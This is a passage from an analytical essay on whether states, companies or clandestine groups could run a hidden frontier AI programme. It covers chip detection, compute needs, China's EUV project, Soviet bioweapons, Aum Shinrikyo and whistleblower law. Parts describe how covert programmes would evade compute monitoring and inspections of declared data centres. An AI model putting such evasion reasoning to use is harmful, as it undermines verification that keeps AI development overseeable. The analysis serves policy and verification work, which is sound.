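That comparison overstates the hidden project's disadvantage, because no single developer has all the world's research chips. If the largest company had a quarter of them, the hidden project would have 1/50 as many as that company and would take 21 times as long. It could also copy ideas that others published or failed to protect. In reply to a reader, the AI Futures Project said that algorithms spread to hidden projects but computing does not. This is why the legal developers in the scenario improve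 their models mostly by adding chips rather than by inventing better methods.

Scott Alexander, who wrote some of the scenario, summarises it in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026). He says that the two countries could find 98.5% of existing chips and that a project using the other 1.5% would need more than a decade to reach an intelligence explosion. If the 1.5% is a share of the world's 200 million chips, the project has 3 million, or 1/33 of the research computing. The same extrapolation then gives a slowdown of about 15 times, so a decade or more is about right if the explosion would otherwise take a year. But Alexander also describes the 1.5% as a share of China's own chips. If China had a seventh of the world's chips in 2029, the project would have only about 430,000.

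The number of chips a project has matters less than how that number compares with everyone else's. Running at 40% of their top speed, 500,000 H100s could repeat the training run for Grok 3, the largest known in July 2025, in a little over three weeks. A project of that size would lead the field if a treaty had stopped frontier research everywhere else, but it would be too far behind to catch up if legal developers were still using 200 times as much computing.

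One reader of the scenario by Kokotajlo's team wanted governments to destroy most AI chips and the factories that make them. One of the scenario's developers replied that 100,000 hidden chips would give little advantage under Plan A, but might give a great deal under a long halt, if the hidden project kept improving its methods for ten years while nobody else did. The reader was less worried. In the AI Futures Project's discussion of the scenario, he put the chance that spies would find such a project at over 70%, and thought that other countries would then bomb it. His figure is a guess, and he gave no calculation for it.

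He also pointed out that chips may mostly fail after about five years of heavy use. A project that needs 20 years would then have to replace all its chips three times, and each purchase would be another chance for someone to notice.

### Whether research needs many chips at all

A secret project would be far easier to hide if its researchers could make important discoveries on a few chips, because nobody can reliably find so few. In *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models*, Barnett (2025) added up the computing reported in the papers that introduced 36 of the innovations used in Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3. He found that about half of the innovations needed fewer than 8 H100-equivalents.

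One of them was the transformer, the design behind nearly all of today's language models. Google researchers introduced it in 2017 and trained their models on a single machine with eight chips, which together had less than a tenth of the speed of one H100. Another quarter of the innovations were faster ways of doing the same arithmetic. Testing those took almost no computation in total, although some needed many chips at once. ZeRO, a method of spreading a model over many chips, was tested on hardware equal to about 50 H100s.

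These figures are lower bounds on the computing that researchers used. Published papers leave out most failed experiments, and often the later work that showed an idea still helped in a large model. Barnett also had to leave out the secret methods of companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic, and these methods may need more computing. But researchers with fewer chips would probably have used them more carefully, and could have run them for longer.

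The hardware needed per innovation roughly doubled each year. If that continues, the median innovation in 2028 will need about 1,000 H100s. A secret project in a university basement would struggle to get that many. A state with 500,000 could run 500 experiments of that size at once.

*On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) examined instead how much the innovations improved efficiency once found. An earlier study had estimated that better methods made training 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023. Gundlach and colleagues removed recent innovations from small models one by one and measured how much more computing the models needed to reach the same accuracy. All the innovations together made training small models less than 100 times more efficient.

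Most of the rest seems to come from ideas that help more as models grow. The researchers compared transformers with LSTMs, an older design that reads text one piece at a time. The transformer needed 7.9 times less computing to reach a modest level of accuracy, and 29 times less to reach a higher level. Extrapolating to the largest models of 2023 gives a gap of about 350 times.

The other idea that depended on scale was a rule for dividing computing between a larger model and more training data. In 2020 OpenAI researchers published a rule that favoured larger models, but in 2022 Google DeepMind researchers found that data should grow as fast as model size. By 2023 following the 2022 rule reduced the computing needed by a factor of 3.7. On a logarithmic scale, the transformer and the 2022 rule together account for 88% of the gain that Gundlach and colleagues could explain.

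The 88% figure is extrapolated from models with at most 29 million adjustable numbers, while frontier models have hundreds of billions or more. But other work supports the general point. The mistake in the 2020 rule came partly from experiments on models that were too small, and a hidden project that could run only small experiments would probably make similar mistakes without finding out.

The two studies are more compatible than they seem. Eight old chips were enough to invent the transformer, but experiments on them could not show that it would one day cut the computing needed by a factor of 350. So a hidden project might come up with good ideas with few chips and still not know which of its many ideas were good. It would need far fewer chips to find out if other developers kept publishing what had worked at scale than if they stopped.

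AI workers would not remove the limit set by computing. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) illustrates this with an extreme model in which better methods raise a system's abilities only as long as there is enough computing to use them. In that model, many automated researchers might find very good methods that had no effect until the project got more chips.

The same paper also gives a reason to doubt that this pattern is inevitable. Researchers may have found methods that suit large models because companies kept building larger models and wanted such methods. A project with a fixed number of chips might direct its AI workers towards methods that suit small training runs, which university laboratories already pursue to some extent. Nobody has tried this with thousands of AI workers, so past progress may be a poor guide to how well it would work.

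This also affects how long governments could rely on counting chips. If the computing needed for a given ability keeps falling by two-thirds a year, a model that takes 500,000 chips to train now will take about 2,000 in five years. But if most of the gains help only large models, the number will fall much more slowly.

### How outsiders find hidden chips

Because few companies supply advanced AI chips, governments looking for a large hidden project can start from those companies' sales records and trace the chips to their owners. They can also check for telling customs data, large payments and unusual demand for electricity, and look from above for big buildings, cooling equipment and waste heat. Astral Codex Ten expects most chips to be easy to find because they are in huge data centres that use as much power as a power station can supply. Rodriguez and Cox, summarising the scenario's argument,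 say that about 99% of AI computing is in large data centres that their owners could declare.

A server with eight H100s draws 10 kilowatts, so a site with 500,000 H100s would use about 625 megawatts, or about a ninth of New York City's average use. A site with the same computing power might use as little as 140 megawatts with the much more efficient chips that Berg and Ho expect by the end of 2027. If the chips were spread over 50 sites, each site would use between 3 and 13 megawatts, as many ordinary data centres do. Splitting the chips makes training slower and harder, though researchers are getting better at training one model across distant sites.

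Smugglers have already moved chips on this scale into China, despite US restrictions on selling advanced AI chips there. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that they brought in between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2025. The median estimate is 660,000, about a third of China's total AI computing. Indictments and press investigations alone point to nearly 300,000.

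Smugglers can clearly move 500,000 chips, but outsiders noticed much of the traffic. The chips also belong to many different buyers, most of whom probably use them for ordinary business. A state that wanted them for one secret project would have to collect them without the sellers, the previous owners or their staff wondering where they had gone.

Tracking individual chips is harder than estimating how many were smuggled. C4ADS (2026), a Washington research group that investigates illicit trade, identified 50 shipments of restricted Nvidia chips that went through Vietnam, India and Malaysia to Hong Kong and China between 2023 and 2025. The shipments were worth about $13.4 million, or about 450 chips at an assumed $30,000 each, which is a tiny fraction of the number Epoch AI estimates were smuggled. An intelligence agency should be able to trace more, because it can intercept messages and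 recruit informants as well as read trade records.

Estimates of China's total computing are too uncertain for an analyst to subtract the chips she can see and tell whether half a million H100-equivalents are missing. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* gives a central estimate of 2.8 million H100-equivalents, out of about 20 million worldwide, with a 90% range of 1.8 million to 4.8 million. Under a deal like Plan A, the two countries would share sales records and let each other's inspectors into data centres and chip factories, which should narrow the range a lot. Without a deal, each would have to rely on its own spies and satellites. The IFP, an American think tank, recommends that US intelligence agencies develop their own ways of monitoring AI computing.

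Inspectors who found every chip would still have to check what the chips were doing, since a declared data centre could run secret research between its ordinary jobs. The AI Futures Project wants both countries to fit monitoring equipment in known data centres, and Rodriguez and Cox report that this equipment might add 0.1–1% to the cost of each new data centre. Scott Alexander expects it to take another one or two years to develop. Scher suggests that inspectors check the instructions people give to AI models on declared chips, because a programme that uses AI workers has to instruct them. The programme could avoid that check by running its AI workers only on hidden chips, but it would then have fewer hidden chips for experiments.

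## How states, companies and clandestine groups differ

Few organisations could obtain half a million AI chips, and those that could have very different ways of keeping them secret. A state can imprison people who talk, while a company can usually only sue them, though it already employs many of the researchers. A clandestine group has to rely on loyalty and fear, because it is hiding from the law as well as from its rivals.

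### What only a state can do

In the United States, a person who leaks classified defence information can get up to ten years in prison on each count. States can also stop researchers from leaving the country, give them false identities and order suppliers not to discuss a sale. A company that tried any of this would probably be breaking the law.

Governments can hide money too. The United States publishes the total budget of its intelligence agencies but not how they divide it up. In 2013 the total was $52.6 billion, and the public learned the details only because Edward Snowden leaked them. 500,000 H100s would cost $15 billion at an assumed $30,000 each, which such a budget could cover over several years. A big cloud company could hide the same purchase more easily because it already buys chips in such quantities, although its directors and auditors would know.

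Democratic governments don't use all of these powers freely. An American programme has to inform some members of Congress, wait months for security clearances and follow its own hiring rules unless it waives them. China has fewer such limits and has used most of a state's powers at once in its effort to make advanced chips.

### The machine in Shenzhen

Manufacturers print the most advanced chips with extreme ultraviolet (EUV) light. Only the Dutch company ASML sells machines that can do this. They cost about $250 million each, and ASML has never sold one to a customer in China, partly because of pressure from the US government. According to Reuters' *Inside China's 'Manhattan Project' to rival Western chip power* (2025), a team in a high-security laboratory in Shenzhen finished a prototype EUV machine in early 2025.

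The team includes former ASML engineers. One was surprised to get an identity card in a false name along with his signing bonus. Inside the compound, he recognised old colleagues who were also using aliases, and his managers told him to call them by their false names. Nobody outside was supposed to know what they were building or that they were there.

Many of the recruits were Chinese-born engineers who had recently retired from ASML. Reuters' sources said such recruits know a great deal and have fewer professional obligations than serving staff. Their absence also goes unnoticed, since nobody expects a retired engineer to publish papers or attend conferences. An AI programme could hardly rely on retirees, because most people who have trained frontier models are still mid-career.

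China apparently also relaxed its citizenship rules. It officially forbids dual nationality, but two people familiar with the recruitment said that some recruits who had become citizens of other countries got Chinese passports and kept their foreign ones. The wider recruitment drive, which began in 2019, offered help with buying a home and signing bonuses starting at 3–5 million yuan ($420,000–700,000). Those bonuses are large for a chip engineer but small compared with what Meta reportedly offered AI researchers.

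The electronics company Huawei coordinates the wider effort, which involves thousands of engineers at companies and state institutes. Its semiconductor staff often sleep at work and may not go home during the working week. Those with sensitive jobs have limited phone access, and teams do not know what the others are doing. In one group, about 100 recent graduates take apart components of lithography machines and try to reassemble them, while a separate camera films each desk. The footage records some tacit knowledge that would otherwise stay with one person, and presumably discourages theft.

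The project hid its progress much better than its general direction. China's wish to make its own advanced chips was public. An optics institute in Changchun, which helped get the prototype working, advertised "uncapped" salaries for lithography researchers on its website. A team under Lin Nan, ASML's former head of light-source technology, filed eight patents on EUV light sources in 18 months. But in April 2025, when the prototype was already running, ASML's chief executive said that China would need "many, many years" to develop the technology.

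By December at least two people who knew about the project had talked to Reuters, so even a state with this much control over its staff kept the finished prototype out of the news for less than a year. Exposure could still do some harm, because the project relies on parts from old ASML machines, sometimes bought through intermediary companies to disguise the buyer. Western governments now have a reason to watch the second-hand market more closely.

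The project seems to be held back more by its optics than by secrecy. When Reuters reported on it, the prototype could produce EUV light but had made no working chips, largely because the researchers couldn't get mirrors and lenses as good as those ASML buys from the German company Zeiss. The government wanted working chips by 2028, but people close to the project thought 2030 was more realistic. ASML took 18 years to get from its first prototype in 2001 to commercial chips in 2019, but it had no existing machine to copy.

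James (2026) reported in August 2026, in *Chinese chipmaking tool roadmaps examined*, that the EUV prototype had still produced no chips. China had meanwhile begun mass-producing an older kind of machine, which uses deep ultraviolet light. Its maker, Aishengna, planned to build about five in 2026 and 20 in 2027, according to The Straits Times' *China starts production of home-grown immersion deep-ultraviolet chipmaking tools, source says*. ASML builds 130 a year, according to James.

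Aishengna shows how a state can partly hide a company. Two state-owned shareholders set it up in August 2023 with registered capital of 7 billion yuan (about $1 billion). It has no website, has published nothing about its work, and never had to persuade private investors. But public records still named its owners and showed that it shared an address with a lithography start-up.

Some developers of other Chinese projects seek publicity. By mid-October 2026 a start-up called Langdao Silex (also translated as Landau Flint) had shown an EUV light source at a Shanghai trade fair. It produces a little over 15 watts, whereas commercial machines need hundreds, according to *Китай впервые показал прототип собственного источника EUV-излучения для передовой литографии* (2026). Experts quoted by Jo (2026), in *China talks up EUV progress, but gap with ASML remains wide*, doubt that China will have a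 commercially viable EUV machine within ten years. One suspects that China publicises its prototypes to persuade the United States that export restrictions are pointless. Another says that state-backed projects have to show results to attract more funding. The need for funding can therefore give a state laboratory, like a start-up, a reason to give up some secrecy.

### What secrecy did to Soviet bioweapons

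The Soviet Union hid a larger programme for much longer. It signed a treaty banning biological weapons in 1972, then expanded its work on them and continued illegally for nearly two decades. Issues in Science and Technology's *Bioweapons from Russia* reports five military sites and nearly 50 other institutes and factories. These worked under the cover of the Academy of Sciences, the agriculture and health ministries, and Biopreparat, a supposedly civilian pharmaceutical organisation.

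Ken Alibek, once Biopreparat's deputy head, said that it had employed more than 30,000 people. Vladimir Pasechnik, the director of one of its institutes, defected on a trip to Paris in October 1989. If only 5,000 employees understood Biopreparat's purpose during the previous 15 years, that makes 75,000 person-years. At the Los Alamos rate of one leak per 1,000 person-years, 75 people would have revealed the secret, but Pasechnik was the first senior scientist known to have done so. Few Soviet scientists could travel abroad, the KGB watched those who did, and no Soviet newspaper would have printed the story.

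The Soviet state could even cover up a fatal accident. In 1979 anthrax escaped from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed more than 60 people. KGB officers took the patients' hospital records, and the government blamed contaminated meat until Boris Yeltsin admitted in 1992 that the military was responsible. American officials had suspected the military within a year but couldn't prove it, and some respected Western scientists found the meat explanation plausible.

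In *Barriers to Bioweapons*, the biosecurity researcher Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley (2012) argues that secrecy damages a programme's science because it restricts the spread of knowledge among the staff. She and a colleague interviewed former Soviet and American bioweapons scientists. In a podcast interview, *Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley on Barriers to Bioweapons* (Hear This Idea), she describes Vector, a Soviet laboratory founded in the 1970s. The leading virologists it recruited had never worked on weapons and spent five years learning how, even with experienced scientists from another site to train them. The Americans, who had nobody to learn from, told her they had needed about 20 years.

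Sealed cells make it harder for scientists to pick up this kind of skill from each other. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley's book, also called *Barriers to Bioweapons*, adds that secrecy, central planning, shortages and political interference were among the things that led Soviet staff to concentrate on following correct procedure and sometimes to fake results. This account of the book comes from *Roundtable, Volume IX, No. 3* (Eden, Egert and colleagues, 2016), a collection of reviews.

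Covert programmes also tend to promote people for loyalty, since a disloyal expert can ruin the programme. Iraq's weapons programmes started with competent scientists and gradually replaced them with supporters of the regime. South Africa put a dentist in charge of one of its bioweapons facilities because the head of the programme trusted him. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley told Hear This Idea that people in jobs beyond their ability may add more secrecy to hide their failures.

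One of the reviewers, the political scientist Jacques Hymans, asks how the Soviet programme achieved anything if its organisation was as bad as Ben Ouagrham-Gormley says. By one defector's account it made hundreds of tons of anthrax, as well as scores of tons of smallpox and plague. The Sverdlovsk leak might have killed tens of thousands if the wind had been blowing towards the city. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley answers that the country had a long tradition of research in the relevant sciences. Hymans suggests that the programme's size and fragmentation may also have helped, because scientists could avoid interference from Moscow, whereas the staff of Iraq's small programme could not avoid Saddam Hussein's. If he is right, dividing a programme into cells can sometimes protect good scientists from bad leaders.

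It is hard to separate the effects of secrecy from the other faults of Soviet planning. The American programme, which broke no treaty, also struggled, partly because it was poorly coordinated and had low priority, and partly because living organisms make unreliable weapons. But bioweapons development was much less competitive than AI. The United States gave up its bioweapons in 1969, so the Soviet Union could work slowly and make up for inefficiency with more people and money. A secret AI programme that worked like Biopreparat would fall behind ordinary companies.

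### The Pentagon's dependence on AI companies

The US government built its own laboratories for nuclear weapons, but it buys frontier AI from companies. In July 2025 the Pentagon gave Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI contracts worth up to $200 million each. Models from major companies already run on classified systems, where they have helped analyse targets in Iran, according to The Decoder's *Pentagon plans to let AI companies train models on classified data*. Until 2026 these models could read classified documents to answer questions, but they were not trained on them.

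In March 2026 a US defence official told MIT Technology Review that the Pentagon was planning to let companies train models on classified data. A copy of a company's model would be trained further in an approved data centre, on material such as surveillance reports and battlefield assessments. The Pentagon would still own the data, and company staff would see it only rarely and with a security clearance. The Pentagon would first try the method on unclassified data, such as commercial satellite images.

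A government would need to recruit fewer scarce researchers if it took a company's model and trained it further in secret. The company's uncleared staff could do the difficult work of building the original model, and a few cleared people could adapt it. The further training should also take far fewer chips than the original run, so the government could hide it more easily.

But the trained model would then contain secrets. A model can sometimes repeat parts of its training data, so a spy who copied the weights might also get the intelligence reports, and an authorised user might learn things her clearance did not cover. The government would therefore have to guard the model as carefully as the documents. The Pentagon would also still depend on the companies for each new generation of models, and foreigners could estimate roughly how capable its versions were by trying the public ones.

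### What a confidentiality agreement can and cannot do

AI companies can't imprison employees who reveal secrets, so they use confidentiality agreements. If an employee breaks hers, the company can sue for damages or ask a court to stop her from using the secrets. These agreements work fairly well on someone who has assets to lose and wants another job in the same city.

Legal enforcement works much less well across borders. In 2019 ASML won $845 million in court from a former engineer it accused of stealing trade secrets. He filed for bankruptcy and, according to court documents cited by Reuters, continued to work in Beijing with the Chinese government's support. European privacy law also limits how far ASML can track former employees. An agreement also can't make a researcher forget what she knows, and it is hard to tell whether she is using a stolen secret or her general experience.

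Companies in California generally can't stop staff from joining a competitor, but British law gives employers more power to do so. In April 2025 Business Insider reported that Google DeepMind had stopped some of its staff in Britain from joining competitors for up to a year, while still paying them. After a year, much of what they knew would probably be out of date.

Companies can put more pressure on staff through shares. Daniel Kokotajlo, of the AI Futures Project, left OpenAI in 2024 and refused to promise never to criticise it, although he expected to lose shares worth most of his family's wealth. The threat of losing shares was strong enough to silence people, but after Vox reported the policy in May 2024, OpenAI said it would not take back anyone's shares.

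### Whistleblowers and the law

A confidentiality agreement also can't legally stop someone from reporting a crime to the authorities. A 2016 US federal law protects people who reveal a trade secret in confidence to an official or a lawyer to report a suspected offence. But a company can train a dangerous model without committing any offence.

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, partly fills this gap. It applies to companies that train models with more than 10²⁶ FLOP, a quarter of the compute used to train Grok 3. These companies may not punish certain employees for reporting a "specific and substantial danger" from a catastrophic risk, or use contracts to stop them from reporting it. The law defines a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or do over $1 billion of damage, in a single incident. The largest companies must also provide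 a way to report concerns anonymously within the company.

These protections cover only employees whose job is to assess or manage critical safety risks, which leaves out contractors and most researchers. The law protects these employees if they report to the state's attorney general, a federal authority or a suitable person inside the company, but not if they go to a newspaper. Large developers must also send a state office regular summaries of the catastrophic risks from using their models internally, but the summaries are exempt from public-records requests. State officials could therefore learn of a dangerous hidden model without the public or commercial rivals finding out.

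In May 2025 Senator Chuck Grassley and colleagues from both parties proposed the AI Whistleblower Protection Act, which would provide wider federal protection and cover contractors as well as employees. Congress had not voted on it by the end of the year. In December President Trump ordered the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws that conflicted with his policy. That order could put SB 53 at risk.

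A government programme can make whistleblowing even harder. American intelligence staff can legally complain to inspectors general and to certain members of Congress, but someone who gives classified documents to a journalist can go to prison even if the documents reveal something illegal.

### A hidden company and a company with hidden results

A company that hid its existence would avoid some of these problems but would have trouble paying for chips. It would need billions of dollars from investors, who would have lawyers and technical advisers examine the company before they invested and would later want to sell their shares. A billionaire could fund the company alone, but most billionaires' wealth is in shares, and in America the directors of a listed company have to disclose when they sell its shares.

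Ilya Sutskever's start-up, Safe Superintelligence, is about as secretive as a company can be while raising billions of dollars. Within three months of its announcement in June 2024 it had raised $1 billion with about ten employees, and in 2025 it raised roughly $2 billion more, at a reported valuation of $32 billion. It had no product and published no research. In March 2025 the Wall Street Journal reported that the company asked job candidates to leave their phones in a signal-blocking container and discouraged staff from mentioning their employer on LinkedIn.

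Safe Superintelligence's investors were mostly paying for Ilya Sutskever's reputation. A hidden company would struggle to raise money on a famous founder's reputation, because it would have to name the founder to potential investors, including those who then declined to invest.

If the company spent all $3 billion on H100s, it would get about 100,000. At 40% of their top speed, these could repeat Grok 3's training run in about four months, but the company would have no money left for salaries, buildings or electricity. A company that wanted to stay at the frontier for several years would need much more money and would have to tell many more people.

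Known companies can hide their results much more easily, and already do so for months at a time. OpenAI finished training GPT-4 in August 2022 and announced it in March 2023. For the last five weeks before the announcement, the public was already using a version of it in Microsoft's Bing search engine, but Microsoft had not confirmed this. AI Futures Project's *Training AGI in Secret would be Unsafe and Unethical* estimates that a new capability typically exists for three to nine months before the public hears about it. That range is the author's guess, but GPT-4's seven months fall within it.

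The same post predicts that companies would hide AGI for longer than that. Their leaders would fear a public outcry, rivals speeding up and governments shutting them down. Meanwhile, they could use the system to build better ones. Only a few dozen people might then be responsible for checking whether it was safe. To prevent this, the author wants companies to publish the best scores of all their models, including unreleased ones, and to give at least 10,000 outside researchers access to any model the companies are still using internally.

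Companies also have reasons to release models sooner. A model that a company doesn't sell brings in no sales revenue. If a rival releases something similar, the secret loses much of its value and the rival gets the customers. Investors also pay for progress they can see. A company that had built something able to speed up its own research several times over might still decide to keep it secret, but it would need enough money to wait.

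### Aum Shinrikyo's weapons

The Japanese religious sect Aum Shinrikyo made the most serious known attempt by a clandestine group to develop biological and chemical weapons. It had about 10,000 members in Japan by 1995, and those who joined its communes gave it their property. It could therefore spend tens of millions of dollars and decide where its members lived and whom they saw. *Aum Shinrikyo* (Danzig, Sageman and colleagues, 2012) reconstructs how the sect used these resources. The researchers interviewed several of the people responsible, some of them on death row (NTI, *Revisiting Aum Shinrikyo*).

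The biological programme failed. Its head, Seiichi Endo, had studied viruses as a graduate student, but the group chose to work with bacteria. It tried to spread botulinum toxin from vehicles in 1990 and anthrax from the roof of a Tokyo building in 1993. The anthrax was a harmless strain used in animal vaccines, and neither attack is known to have killed anyone. Richard Danzig said when he presented the first edition of the report that growing bacteria takes "a hands-on feel", whereas a trained chemist can follow a recipe (CNAS, *Cult Demonstrates Chemical Terrorism Threat*, 2011).

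Aum had a trained chemist, Masami Tsuchiya, who made the nerve agent sarin in 1993. The group then built a plant to produce about 70 tonnes of it, at a commonly quoted cost of $30 million, but the plant never worked properly. In June 1994 Aum released laboratory-made sarin in the city of Matsumoto, killing eight people.

Aum then lost most of what it had built by trying to conceal it. Neighbours had complained about the smell from its compound near Mount Fuji, and on 1 January 1995 a newspaper reported that police had found traces of sarin in the soil there. Aum destroyed its stock and disguised the plant. In March its leader, Shoko Asahara, expected a police raid, so the chemists hurriedly made a new batch, which was only about 30% pure. On 20 March five members released it on the Tokyo underground. The attack killed 13 people and injured more than 5,500, according to Zanders (2016), in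 *Assessing the Risk of Chemical and Biological Weapons Proliferation to Terrorists*.

Secrecy and an emphasis on loyalty had already limited the group's skill. Asahara gave important jobs to people he trusted. Danzig and colleagues conclude that Aum's strict hierarchy made the programmes easy to start and fund but distorted their development and the leaders' judgement of their progress. Members who objected risked isolation or death, so there was little honest criticism. The biologists couldn't ask outside specialists for help. Eden and colleagues note that they also lost some of their practical knowledge when they moved from Tokyo to Mount Fuji for greater security.

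Aum killed people despite its blunders, which shows that clandestine groups can be dangerous even when they are inept. A few amateurs with one good chemist developed a weapon that most governments would have expected only a state to make. Danzig and colleagues think the chemical programme was more capable than the Tokyo attack suggested, and they stress that the group persisted through repeated failures and accidents. The police were slow to act, partly because Aum was legally a religion.

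A poor result is worth much less in frontier AI. Sarin that is 30% pure can kill a train passenger, but a group that managed only 30% of a frontier training run would have a model roughly a year behind the leaders, and could download a better open-weight model for free.

Training a model like Grok 3 also costs far more than building a sarin plant. The $30 million Aum is said to have spent on its plant would buy 1,000 H100s at $30,000 each, which would need about 32 years to repeat Grok 3's training run and would draw over a megawatt of electricity throughout. Philip Egert, another of the reviewers in the 2016 roundtable, thinks such a group would struggle to get reliable power without being detected even for a bioweapons laboratory. A drug cartel might have more money than Aum did, but it would have to persuade researchers who can legally earn millions to work for criminals instead.

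Egert also points out that terrorist groups compare a difficult weapon with easier ones, and usually have cheaper ways to kill people. By the same reasoning, a clandestine group that wanted powerful AI would probably misuse an existing model or steal the weights of a better one. Either would be dangerous, but neither would require a secret research programme.

### Whether only states can do it

Probably only a state can hide a whole programme of this kind for many years. Biopreparat needed censorship, control over travel and a budget that no one outside the government could question. No company is known to have hidden anything comparable.

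A leading AI company is better placed than the American government to hide results for six months or a year. It already has the researchers, the chips, the customers' data and an innocent reason for owning its data centres. In the earlier worked example, a government programme that followed its own rules could hire only six of the 150 best people, and a leading company may well already employ more than six of them. Over a longer period, the company has no good way to deal with staff who leave for a rival, investors who want to see results, or employees who think the public ought to know.

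A government and a company working together could make up for each other's weaknesses, as the Chinese state and Huawei apparently do. The AI Futures Project argues that an American company hiding AGI would want to tell the White House. A president who learned of the project from a whistleblower might shut it down, but one who was already part of it would be more likely to treat the whistleblower as a traitor. Officials could also improve the company's security and discredit people who talked. But each official the company told might leak the secret, and a president might take control of the project or announce it for political reasons. The company's foreign researchers might also lose access, as happened with Anthropic's models in June 2026.

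The arrangement would probably hide more from the American public than from China, since the author expects Chinese spies to find out anyway. The table compares the organisations acting alone.

| Constraint | State | Known company with hidden results | Hidden company | Clandestine group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hiring | American vetting is slow and strict; China offered bonuses, passports and false names | Already employs many of the best people | Cannot use a famous founder openly | Chooses loyal people, who often lack the skill |
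| Sealed cells | Can isolate teams and make staff live on site, which harms the science | Staff accept mild barriers but resist strict ones | Too small to gain much from them | Enforces them through fear, which also stops criticism |
| Outside contact | Can forbid it, but loses criticism and new skills | Keeps its customers, conferences and new recruits | Has to avoid most of it | Has almost none |
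| Leaks | Prison and travel bans deter insiders but do not stop foreign spies | Relies on lawsuits and shares; some whistleblowers have legal protection | Investors and suppliers know the secret too | Threatens or kills people who talk; accidents attract the police |
| Computing | Can hide the cost in a large budget, but not a very large site | Has ordinary data centres as cover | Needs billions from people who must keep quiet | Could afford perhaps 1,000 chips on Aum's budget |
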